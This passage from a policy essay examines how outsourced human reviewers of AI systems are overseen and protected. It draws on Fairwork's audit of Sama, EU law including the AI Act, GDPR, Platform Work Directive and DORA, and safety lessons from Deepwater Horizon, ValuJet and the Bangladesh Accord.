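Sama agreed to the follow-up but did not give Fairwork access to its sites in Kenya and Uganda or approve a survey of all staff. Fairwork instead found 32 current and recent workers through unions, workers' groups and a public call on social media. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call, so the interviews can't show how common a problem was. But Sama's managers couldn't prepare the building or see who was talking, as managers can during a factory visit.

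Several workers said they were afraid to speak up. Sama employed them on fixed-term contracts and could leave them "benched" without pay while they waited to hear whether they would get another contract. Fear of being benched kept some of them from raising problems. "Freedom of speech is there on paper but not in practice," one said. In the terms used for overseers, their right to complain was formal but not effective.

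One of Fairwork's criteria is that workers suffer no disadvantage for voicing concerns. Sama did not earn that point, although Fairwork notes that a missing point means insufficient evidence, not proof of a violation. Sama promised to keep workers' past complaints out of decisions about renewing their contracts, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether that would work.

The assessment is also relevant to the smart glasses case. The Next Web reported that annotators had no mechanism for flagging footage that they believed people had not agreed to. Fairwork found that Sama did have grievance and whistleblowing channels in 2025, but the examples it gives concern the workers' own treatment, such as harassment and maternity leave. It does not report whether annotators could use these channels to object to a client's footage, or whether an objection would have reached Meta. Fairwork was assessing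 working conditions, so it had no particular reason to check. It came closer than TÜV SÜD to learning why a worker might stay silent, but it did not test what would happen if a worker raised an objection.

Fairwork's audit of Sama also did not go below the first supplier, leaving out the roughly 1% of Sama's workforce hired through a company in India. Fairwork did reach subcontractors of Humans in the Loop, another annotation company, which put the researchers in touch with them. Some worked amid armed conflict but still met the researchers and supplied evidence. This access depended on the company's willingness to make the introductions. Fairwork (2025) gave Humans in the Loop six points.

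### What a log leaves out

Auditors should find hidden subcontracting easier to detect in outsourced AI work than in sewing. A garment factory can send an order to another workshop without leaving a trace in the buyer's records, whereas an agent must log in to respond to a Waymo car. McNamara writes that Waymo logs every interaction. The company also limits each account to the tasks its owner is certified to do. If a vendor quietly gave a shift to an agency, the agency's workers would have to obtain or borrow accounts, company devices and badges.

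The bank could use its own system in the same way. If the login records show forty people on the night queue and the vendor has thirty on its payroll, the bank should ask about the other ten. It would have to compare the two figures, though. The middleman's inspectors knew for some time where the orders were, but nobody asked them to write it down until a disaster happened.

A log records what people did, but an overseer's silence is harder to interpret. Waymo's records from East Oltorf Street presumably include the agent's "No" and the second it arrived, but they would not show whether the agent missed the stop arms or saw them and misunderstood the question. If Sama's records contained no complaints about bathroom videos, the annotators might have had no concerns, or they might have wanted to keep their jobs.

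More monitoring would not necessarily solve this. Sama stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software in 2023, after Fairwork's first assessment, but one worker still said he always felt watched. Workers who feel watched are unlikely to report a tentative concern through a system that their manager reads.

Having different people review the same material would help more. Suppose a client takes 1,000 clips that a vendor's annotators have already labelled and gives them to reviewers with secure jobs. The reviewers flag twelve clips that should never have been in the queue, of which the annotators had flagged two. The log doesn't show why the annotators didn't flag the other ten, so someone has to ask them, in confidence and away from the vendor's office. Better instructions will help if the annotators didn't recognise the problem, but not if they recognised it and said nothing.

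## Who is answerable in law when oversight is subcontracted?

A client that learns its vendor's annotators said nothing about ten clips can ask them why. The law determines whether the client must ask or may leave the matter to the vendor. The European Union has written the most detailed rules on this, many of them in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in July 2026.

Most of the Act's human oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. The others are used for purposes the Act lists in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

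### How the AI Act divides the work

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

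Under Article 26, the deployer chooses who oversees the system, and must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system.

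Article 25 requires a developer and a firm that supplies it with components or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Brown (2023) argued in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that deployers need information from further up the chain and a way to send problems back to whoever can fix them. The Article 25 agreement covers only the developer's dealings with its own suppliers, so it does not cover the vendor that supplies a deployer's reviewers.

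An annotation vendor arguably counts as a supplier to the developer. If so, their agreement could require the vendor to report gaps in the labelling instructions. But the article is meant to help the developer comply, and it gives annotators no right to know what their labels are for.

A company can also take on the developer's duties by changing a system. If a bank buys a model for detecting fraud and starts using it to decide who gets a loan, the bank becomes the developer in law, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. The original developer must tell the bank about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the model into a high-risk system.

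None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, postpones them until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Developers therefore have no official standard yet for effective oversight.

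### Can a vendor's employee satisfy Article 26?

A deployer can probably assign human oversight to a vendor's staff, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets conditions for the overseer but none for the overseer's employer. The article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The deployer could divide the job, with a vendor's reviewer overriding individual outputs and one of the deployer's managers deciding whether to stop the system.

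The reviewer's location should not matter either. The Act covers deployers located in the EU. It also covers developers that sell there, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A German lender would have the same duties whether its vendor's reviewers work in Berlin or Manila.

The Act does not define "authority", so it is harder to say how much is enough. Suppose the lender's AI scores mortgage applicants, and a vendor's reviewer may reverse any refusal. The vendor counts each reversal as an error and will fire her if she makes five errors in a month. She has formal authority, but a court could reasonably require effective authority, since Article 14 is about effective oversight. On that reading, the lender would breach Article 26 because of a vendor rule that it may never have seen.

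The lender can make the vendor promise to train its reviewers and sue if it doesn't, but the duty under Article 26 remains the lender's. Proving that the lender breached that duty may be difficult. Article 16 requires a developer to demonstrate that its system complies when an authority makes a reasoned request. Article 26 doesn't require deployers such as the lender to do the same, though they must cooperate with the authorities. An investigator might therefore have to work out from contracts, training records and logs whether the reviewer could overrule the system in practice.

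Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI to score people's credit, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe in the assessment how they will carry out human oversight, and notify the authority of the results. This gives the authorities a starting point, but deployers do not have to state who employs the overseers.

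Article 26 also doesn't settle whether a vendor's knowledge counts as the deployer's. Suppose a reviewer notices that the model refuses nearly everyone from one town, but her team leader at the vendor doesn't pass the warning on. If the vendor's knowledge doesn't count, the lender may have no "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. A lender that hears less from its vendor would then have to act less often. A regulator could argue that a lender with no working route for warnings has failed to monitor the system. For banks, though, following the EU's rules on internal governance in financial services counts as meeting the monitoring duty.

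The European Commission has not yet resolved these questions. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised later guidance on the duties of developers and deployers, and separate guidelines on Article 25. Neither this draft nor its final version will bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

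### Similar reviewers, different rules

The chapter on listed purposes in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) closes two possible loopholes. Under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is listed, so a company can't take its system off the list just by hiring people to check it. Public authorities can't avoid the rules by outsourcing either, because a listed purpose that concerns them also covers private firms to which they delegate the task.

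Classifying by purpose can nevertheless put two reviewers who do nearly the same job under different rules:

| What the AI is for | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit for a mortgage | Yes |
| Flagging possible fraud in applications for public sickness benefits | Yes |
| Deciding which healthcare applications an outside body should examine in depth | Yes |
| Detecting forged documents in loan applications | No |
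| Detecting money laundering | No, unless the system also assesses credit |

The European Commission counts the sickness-benefit system as high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a benefit, even though a person then decides whether there was fraud. A flag on a bank payment can also leave someone without money they need, but detecting payment fraud is not a listed purpose. The draft leaves fraud detection outside the credit category even when a lender may later use the result to assess a borrower.

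A European version of WISeR, the American pilot in which software and clinicians review Medicare requests, would probably fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. EU vehicle law governs robotaxis instead. The European Parliament and Council expect such laws to eventually adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Those would include the duty to design for oversight in Article 14, but not the deployer's duty to choose capable people in Article 26. The AI Act doesn't list content moderation as a high-risk purpose, although the Digital Services Act makes large platforms report on their moderators.

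### A reviewer who can change the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies to outsourced reviewers who handle personal data. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. A company may make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

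A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require meaningful oversight by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. A vendor's employee can meet this test, but one who sees only the score and a summary would have trouble.

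To find out whether its reviewers have real power, a company could use the EDPS's checklist for EU institutions. The law firm DLA Piper's commentary *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* describes the checklist as useful well beyond those institutions.

One company may also make the decision that another announces. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies them to lenders. When a woman whose loan application had failed asked about her score, SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

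In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the lender's action counted as a decision. The applicant would then have to ask the lender how the score worked, and the lender often wouldn't know. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty under Article 22.

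The ruling matters for outsourced review because it depends on how heavily the client relies on the score. If a lender's reviewers rarely depart from the score, the lender may be drawing strongly on it, even when they are right to agree. The court set no percentage, so a low override rate would be evidence of strong reliance but not proof. A lender whose staff actually reach their own decisions has a stronger argument that the decision is its own.

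Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a *controller*, and a vendor that handles the data on the controller's instructions is a *processor*. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it passes the data to another firm, known as a *sub-processor*. The processor must impose the same data protection duties on that firm and remains fully liable to the controller if the firm fails to meet them.

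These rules should at least stop firms from being added to the chain without the client's knowledge. A clothing brand had no comparable right over unauthorised subcontracting of sewing unless its contract included one. But the duties that pass down the chain protect the data, and they don't require anyone to tell the sub-processor's staff when the model changes.

### Protection for people who override

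The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 explicitly protects one group of overseers from dismissal, those at digital labour platforms. These platforms use automated systems to organise paid work through a website or app. The directive can cover annotation platforms as well as delivery apps, as long as people do the work in the EU. It would not cover the Venezuelan annotators whom Miceli and Posada interviewed.

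The directive requires a platform to have enough people to oversee the automated systems that manage its workers. Those people need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

This goes further than Article 26 of the AI Act, which mentions support but not dismissal. But the protection is narrow. Suppose an annotation platform's software suspends Olivia for low scores, and an overseer named Marc restores her account. The directive protects Marc from punishment for overriding the suspension. Olivia can ask for an explanation and a review, but she gets no equivalent protection for telling the client that its labels are wrong.

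The directive also covers people who work through an *intermediary*, which is any firm in the subcontracting chain between the platform and the worker. Member states must ensure that these people have the same protection as those who deal directly with the platform. Where appropriate, national law can make the platform and the intermediary jointly liable, so a worker could claim from either.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private platform.

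### Is the client the employer?

Two lawsuits in Kenya have raised the question of whether a client can be answerable as an employer for people its vendor hired. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. In 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Meta, more than 180 other moderators brought a second case, alleging that they had lost their jobs unlawfully. Meta argued that it had not employed any of them and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it.

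In June 2023, a judge in the second case provisionally found that Meta was the moderators' main employer and Sama its agent, citing Meta's ownership of the digital work and workspace. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases and allowed the moderators to sue it in Kenya. The court left it to a trial to determine whether Meta owed them anything.

The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024, would have made the outsourcing firm, and not its client, answerable for claims by the firm's workers. Supporters of such a rule can argue that foreign clients will take their contracts elsewhere if they risk becoming the employer of thousands of people they never hired. But a vendor may have little money left to pay such claims once its main client leaves, a risk that Sama's liquidation illustrates.

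If courts treat control over the work as a sign of employment, a cautious client may avoid training the vendor's moderators or answering their questions, even though the moderators need a direct line to the client and lack one. A shield would remove that reason for keeping away, but it would also let a client set the targets, software and rules without answering to the people who work under them. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by stating that training overseers and taking their warnings does not by itself make a client their employer.

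The EU's due-diligence directive requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and to prevent or end it. After a revision in early 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They must comply from July 2029.

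Unlike most factory audits, the directive can reach beyond the first supplier. A large company has to look hardest where harm is most likely and most severe, even if a subcontractor does the work. The directive covers rights including fair working conditions and privacy, so it could be relevant both to an annotator's unpaid waiting time and to the people an annotator sees undressing in footage from smart glasses.

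Workers' representatives can also complain directly to the client about such harm. But an inaccurate fraud model or a badly drawn list of vehicle types would rarely count as harm to human rights, so most warnings an overseer might give would not qualify. The 2026 revision dropped a common EU rule on compensating victims and left that question to national law.

### What is the overseer there to do?

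The person doing the overseeing seems to differ between these laws. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) distinguishes between the overseer as a *final decision-maker*, a *system operator* and a *supply-chain input*. Each role involves a different relationship with the organisation that controls the system, and different consequences for who is answerable when things go wrong.

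The first two have plausible examples in EU law. A loan officer who approves a refusal, so that it is not fully automated under the GDPR, is a final decision-maker. Someone who monitors a high-risk system under the AI Act and can stop it is a system operator. A vendor's moderator or annotator looks more like a supply-chain input, because the client buys a quantity of human judgement to use in a process the client controls.

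An outsourced reviewer can have more than one of these roles. The agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin worked much like a supply-chain input, giving one fact and moving on to the next car. Once the car drove past the bus, it was easy to see the agent as the final decision-maker. A vendor's contract could encourage this view by requiring the reviewer's name to be recorded beside a decision that the client's rules largely determined.

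Goldenfein doubts that human oversight achieves its stated aims. On this account, studies consistently find that human overseers don't improve a system's performance, can't bring automation under human control, and take blame they don't deserve. Laws keep requiring overseers because they help managers comply with regulation, keep the organisation's process efficient and decide where liability falls.

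This explains a good deal about outsourced review, where a client can buy a few seconds of someone's attention, cite it to a regulator and blame the vendor for mistakes. But the claim that oversight doesn't improve performance is too sweeping. Goldenfein also criticises the experiments in this field as too stylised to generalise from, and if that is right, they can't show that oversight fails in general either. A reviewer with the customer's file, enough time and a secure job may add a lot, even if one with three minutes and no power over the rules may add nothing.

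*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should distinguish between kinds of human involvement and assign responsibility accordingly, so that the human does not become a scapegoat. A person who can only press "approve" at the end should carry less responsibility than one who can question the system and change how it works.

### The bank's night reviewer under EU law

If the invented bank is in the EU, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act probably don't apply to its fraud model, even after December 2027, because the Act doesn't list detecting payment fraud as a high-risk purpose. If they don't apply, the bank has no duty under Article 26 to ensure that the night reviewer is competent or has any authority.

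Article 4 of the AI Act already covers the night reviewer. It requires developers and deployers of any AI system to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the system on their behalf. The reviewer is two contracts removed from the bank, but she works on its behalf. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy as far as possible, but now they only have to support its development. The bank doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short online course might be enough, even if it doesn't cover last week's update to the model.

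The GDPR applies too, because the payments contain personal data. The bank is the controller and the vendor is its processor. If the agency handles the data itself, it is a sub-processor, and the vendor needs the bank's authorisation to use the agency. If the agency only lends the vendor a worker who follows the vendor's instructions, it may not count as a sub-processor, and the bank might never learn that the agency is involved.

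Article 22 of the GDPR would apply only if holding a payment seriously affected the customer. An hour's delay probably wouldn't, but a block that made a tenant miss the rent might. In that case, the bank would need to ensure that the reviewer could release the payment and had enough information to decide whether to do so. The SCHUFA ruling would not obviously make the developer responsible, because the bank runs the model itself. The developer would be closer to SCHUFA's position if it calculated the scores for its own purposes and supplied them to banks.

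The Platform Work Directive would help the reviewer only if the agency were a digital labour platform, for example one whose app assigns shifts automatically. If the app closed her account after she raised a false alarm, she could ask for an explanation and a review, but she would not gain any power over the bank's model.

The AI Act would demand more if the same companies scored people applying for loans:

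| | Payment fraud | Credit scoring, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supports its staff's AI literacy | Must also design the system for effective oversight |
| Bank | Supports reviewers' AI literacy | Must also assign capable reviewers, monitor the system and assess its effect on rights |
| Vendor | No oversight duty under the Act | None, unless it uses the system under its own authority |
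| Agency | No oversight duty under the Act | None, unless it uses the system under its own authority |

If the vendor ran the credit model itself and passed the scores to the bank, the vendor could be the deployer. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which a credit agency deploys a system and shares its scores with lenders. The vendor would then have a duty to choose capable overseers, although the bank would still know the customers best.

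Even in the credit-scoring case, the Act regulates only the last stage of passing on a warning. The bank must inform the developer or distributor once it has reason to believe the model presents a risk. But the night reviewer's warning must first go through the agency and the vendor, and the Act does not require either firm to pass it on. Whether it reaches the bank depends on what the contracts require and how the people who handle it behave.

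## What keeps knowledge and authority with the person doing the work?

If neither the agency nor the vendor has a legal duty to pass on the night reviewer's warning, the bank needs another way to hear it. Oil companies, airlines and clothing brands have tried to get contracted workers to speak up about danger. Some of their remedies give the worker more power and others pass information to someone who lacks it, so the right choice depends on whether power or information was missing.

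### The right to stop work

Under *stop-work authority*, anyone on a site may halt a job they think is dangerous, whoever employs them. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore safety in the United States, made it compulsory in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The rule gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work that poses an imminent danger, in the wording reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*

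Oil companies had such policies before the law required them. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon lost control of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and explosions and a fire killed 11 people. BP was the operator, the company in charge of the well. Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Of the 126 people aboard, 118 worked for contractors, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

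BP, Transocean and Halliburton each had a stop-work policy. According to the official inquiry's report, published by BSEE, every witness knew about the authority to stop work. Nobody used it that day, although the crew encountered many anomalies.

Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason nobody stopped the work. A month earlier, auditors from Lloyd's Register had found a strong team culture and a good deal of mutual trust on the rig, but also that workers did not always recognise the hazards around them: "They don't know what they don't know." The inquiry found no evidence that the crew were aware of the multiple anomalies on 19 and 20 April, and a right to stop work is of little use to people who think it is going well.

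The division of work between companies may have made this worse. BP and Transocean had a "bridging document" that linked their safety procedures, but it left out well control, which BP's policy said such a document should cover. The inquiry called the lack of a common approach to well control a possible contributing cause. According to gCaptain, Halliburton said that contractors on such wells routinely make recommendations to a single point of contact, the well owner. A contractor could therefore see part of the problem and depend on BP to combine what each contractor knew.

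Money also made caution harder. Cost-related items determined 60% of a Transocean rig worker's bonus, and safety 20%. The inquiry found no evidence that the bonuses directly rewarded postponing maintenance, but said they created conflicting priorities. On the day of the blowout, a BP contractor suggested an extra cleaning run. BP's John Guide replied, "[w]e will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed." Guide had a point, since no one can prove afterwards that a successful precaution was necessary.

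Fear better explains the November 2012 explosion on one of Black Elk Energy's production platforms. Three contractors employed all 24 people aboard, and investigators found that fear of losing their jobs kept workers from stopping the work. They may have understood the danger better than the Deepwater Horizon's crew did, but they didn't feel free to act on it.

The CSB adds that if workers have a "responsibility" to stop dangerous work, rather than only a right, their employer can blame them for an accident they failed to prevent. British and Norwegian rules let workers' safety representatives act but don't require them to. Contractors' workers can help elect these representatives in both countries and in Australia. A British representative can inspect equipment, investigate complaints and go to the regulator, all without losing pay. When the CSB reported, the American rules on consulting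 workers covered only the operator's own employees.

The CSB credits the British system with making workers more committed to safety programmes, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents. The main drawback of stop-work authority is lost production and, for the bank, any fraud that gets through while the model is off. Under the American rules, the operator designates one person on each facility with "ultimate work authority", who decides when the danger has passed and work can restart. A bank would need someone similar on duty at night.

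### Staying responsible for contracted repairs

An American airline that hires another firm to maintain its aircraft remains responsible for their airworthiness, under a 1964 rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. For certain important work, a later rule from the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, also requires the airline to be "directly in charge" and supervise the contractor. Under a separate aviation rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), a person directly in charge need not watch every worker constantly but must be available when a question needs a decision from someone more senior. Certain jobs also need a separate inspection by someone other than the mechanic who did the work.

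The 1964 rule was over thirty years old when ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida on 11 May 1996, killing all 110 people aboard. ValuJet had hired a maintenance firm, SabreTech, to work on some aircraft. SabreTech's mechanics removed old oxygen generators, small canisters that become very hot when they go off. Each unused generator needed a plastic safety cap. SabreTech had none in stock, and its contract apparently made ValuJet responsible for supplying them. Neither company did, and the uncapped generators ended up in Flight 592's cargo hold, where they started a fire.

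The NTSB's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* shows how many people had noticed part of the problem:

| Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Some of SabreTech's mechanics | The generators needed caps | Told supervisors, but didn't check that anyone got the caps |
| SabreTech's supervisors | Mechanics had told them about the caps | Took no action to get them |
| A SabreTech inspector | The generators needed caps | Signed the final inspection after supervisors said the shipping department would handle it |
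| ValuJet's representative at SabreTech | The generators had no caps and were dangerous if set off | Had them moved, but did nothing about the caps |
| SabreTech's shipping staff | Nobody had told them what the boxes contained | Packed them for ValuJet |

ValuJet retained legal responsibility and had a representative at the contractor's site. The representative spoke directly to the mechanics, saw the fault and worked for the company that was supposed to supply the caps, but the warning did not lead to a correction. The NTSB named ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractor as one of the probable causes, alongside SabreTech's failure to prepare and label the generators properly.

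A better work card might have helped. The card that SabreTech's mechanics used required safety caps but did not mention that unused generators needed special handling or explain how to dispose of them. Another airline's card for the same job included instructions to set the generators off safely, keep them where they were and "immediately notify the environmental affairs manager". From those few extra lines, mechanics could learn what the danger was and whom to tell.

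According to the Federal Register in 2010, offshore rules also hold the operator accountable for overall safety, including whether contractors and subcontractors have suitable safety policies. Two years later, the workers on Black Elk's platform still kept quiet. A client that remains responsible has a reason to listen, but someone still has to make it safe and worthwhile for workers to speak up.

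### Buyers who bind themselves

After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, European clothing buyers and labour unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh to improve safety in factories the buyers didn't own. It provided for independent inspections and a confidential complaints channel. Workers could refuse, without losing pay, work they reasonably believed was unsafe. Buyers also agreed to drop suppliers that would not cooperate and to negotiate terms that let factories pay for repairs.

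Under the Accord, buyers agreed that the unions could take them to binding arbitration if they broke their promises. By the Accord's own count, factories later fixed most of the hazards that the first inspections found. It is hard to say how much of this the Accord caused, because governments, journalists and other buyers were also putting pressure on Bangladesh's factories at the time.

Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause. They formed a separate group of 29 buyers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) describes a randomised trial that came out of one of the Alliance's programmes. Bangladeshi law already required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. The Alliance itself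 set out to enforce the law.

The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 of them to enter the programme immediately, while the other 43 waited. Two workers and two managers from each committee received two days of training. The committee then wrote an action plan and sent the Alliance evidence of each required activity within a few days. The Alliance checked compliance by phone, email and site visit for six months. A factory that repeatedly failed to comply risked suspension by all 29 buyers. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in its five and a half years.

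The 2023 version of the study gives these results from three to four months into the programme:

| Outcome | Difference from the factories that waited |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.20 standard deviations better |
| Physical safety and awareness of safety | 0.15 standard deviations better |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic | 15–16% lower, in 62 factories with records |
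| Injuries in the factory's official register | Slightly higher, mostly minor ones |
| Wages and employment | No sign of harm |
| Output per worker | No clear change; a loss above 3.4% is unlikely |

The gain of 0.15 standard deviations was small, enough to move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. After the intensive checks ended, compliance stayed higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. Factories with good management gained the most. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

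Clinic visits fell while recorded injuries rose, probably because workers were safer and more willing to report minor injuries. A bank that opens a new reporting line should therefore expect more warnings at first, even if the model has not got worse. If the bank judged the vendor by how few warnings came in, it would penalize the vendor for better reporting.

Boudreau also looked at why the committees helped. Their minutes became longer and more focused on action, and workers seemed to report more safety problems, although that estimate is imprecise. She found little evidence that workers had gained bargaining power. The committees seem to have done more to pass knowledge to managers than to give workers authority.

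The Alliance's threat worked partly because it came from many buyers at once. A single bank can only threaten to withdraw its own business, which may not worry a vendor with fifty clients. Several banks that use the same vendor could agree on common terms for its reviewers, although competition lawyers would need to review the agreement first.

### Knowing who is in the chain

A bank can't protect a reviewer if it doesn't know who employs them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses this problem for the technology services that financial firms buy. Its detailed rules on subcontracting came into force on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

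The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets rules for subcontracting services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions. Before signing a contract, the firm must decide whether the supplier may subcontract the service. If so, the supplier must be able to identify its subcontractors and tell the firm about them. Each subcontractor must give the firm and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does.

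A supplier must notify the bank before making a significant change to its subcontracting. It can go ahead only if the bank approves or lets the notice period end without objecting. If the supplier ignores an objection, the bank can end the contract, provided the contract gives it that right. The bank keeps its full legal responsibility however many firms are involved.

Silence counts as consent under these rules, so a bank gains little if nobody reads the notices. The bank's right to see the whole chain may also be weaker than regulators first intended. According to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, a company guide, the Commission rejected an earlier draft because an article on monitoring the chain went beyond what DORA allowed. The final text still describes it as essential to identify the whole chain when it is long or complex.

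DORA would probably cover a fraud model that the developer runs for the bank as an online service. An agency that only supplies people to read alerts is probably not providing a technology service, so the bank would have to copy DORA's rules into its contract with the vendor. The drawback is that a vendor that is ten reviewers short tonight can't wait a month for approval, but the bank could approve several agencies in advance.

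The bank would then know about the agency, but the agency's reviewer would know no more about the bank. Under DORA, information about subcontractors goes up the chain to the client, while the developer's update notice has to go down it.

### Employees, contractors and planted threats

Bringing the night reviewers onto the bank's payroll would remove two contracts. The best way to judge this remedy is to compare employees and contractors doing the same job. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program*, a 2012 report by Congress's auditor, makes this comparison for bag screeners at American airports, though it does not involve AI.

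The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employs the screeners at most American airports. In 2012, private contractors did the job at 16 airports under TSA oversight. The law required the contractors to at least match TSA's pay and benefits, which reduced one of the usual differences between employees and outsourced workers.

In one of the tests, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. If a screener presses the "threat" button for one of these pictures, a message appears at once to show that it was fake. If no message appears, the threat may be real and a screener searches the bag. The detection rate is the share of fake threats that screeners catch.

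GAO compared each private airport with the average for airports in the same risk category between 2009 and 2011. The private airports did better on planted threats in about half the comparisons. They mostly did better on annual tests of screeners' skills but worse in covert evaluations of how screeners communicated with passengers and carried out procedures. The government kept the exact figures secret.

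GAO warned that these differences were not necessarily due entirely to who employed the screeners. Most of the private airports were small, and factors such as checkpoint layout and the number of inexperienced travellers also affect results. The comparison still counts against the view that contractors will always notice less, at least when the client oversees the work, tests the workers and requires decent pay. It does not show whether a contracted screener who finds a flaw in the procedures can get them changed.

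Contracting may even free the client's managers to oversee the work. Four of the six federal security directors GAO interviewed liked having less responsibility for staffing, and one said it left directors more time to check that screeners followed procedures. Half of the 26 airport operators GAO surveyed saw flexible staffing as a major advantage of using contractors, but all 26 had applied to do so, and TSA said its own staffing could be flexible too. If the bank hired its own night reviewers, it would have to recruit them, cover their sick leave and find work for them on quiet nights.

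Planted faults are useful whoever employs the reviewers, because real frauds are too rare for a small random recheck to distinguish careful reviewers from hasty ones. Suppose a reviewer handles 150 alerts a shift for a bank, and the bank adds three fake frauds to each shift. After 20 shifts, she has seen 60 fakes. A reviewer who catches 70% of frauds will find about 42 of them, and one who catches 90% will find about 54, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. At $2 an alert, the test costs the bank $120 per reviewer.

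The fakes have to look real, and the bank must make sure that nobody's money depends on them. They would also double the number of frauds a reviewer sees, which might make her more alert. The bank could deal with this by planting fakes permanently, so that any extra alertness lasts.

### An illustration: contract terms for the bank

The following terms are invented for the bank's chain, to show how it could combine these remedies.

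| Term | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A duty manager at the bank is on call all night and may exempt a payee, move the threshold or switch the model off | A warning reaches someone who can act | Night cover by a senior employee |
| Any reviewer may call the duty manager without asking the vendor or agency | A team leader can't block a warning | False alarms |
| Reviewers see a plain summary of every model update before their next shift | They can recognise a fault the update caused | The developer's consent, and someone to write the summary |
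| The bank pays the vendor $10 for each written warning, right or wrong, up to 200 a month | The vendor no longer loses money when a reviewer spends 15 minutes on a warning | At most $2,000 a month, as much as one missed fraud |
| A decision that a reviewer disputes does not affect her quality score until the bank's investigators have looked at it | She can disagree with the expected answer without an automatic penalty | Investigators' time |
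| The vendor uses only agencies that the bank has approved, and gives 30 days' notice of a new one | The bank knows who employs its reviewers | Slower hiring |
| Neither firm may cut a reviewer's shifts because she raised a warning in good faith or failed to raise one | She has less to fear from speaking up, and less reason to hide what she saw | Firms find it harder to drop someone who raises many false alarms |

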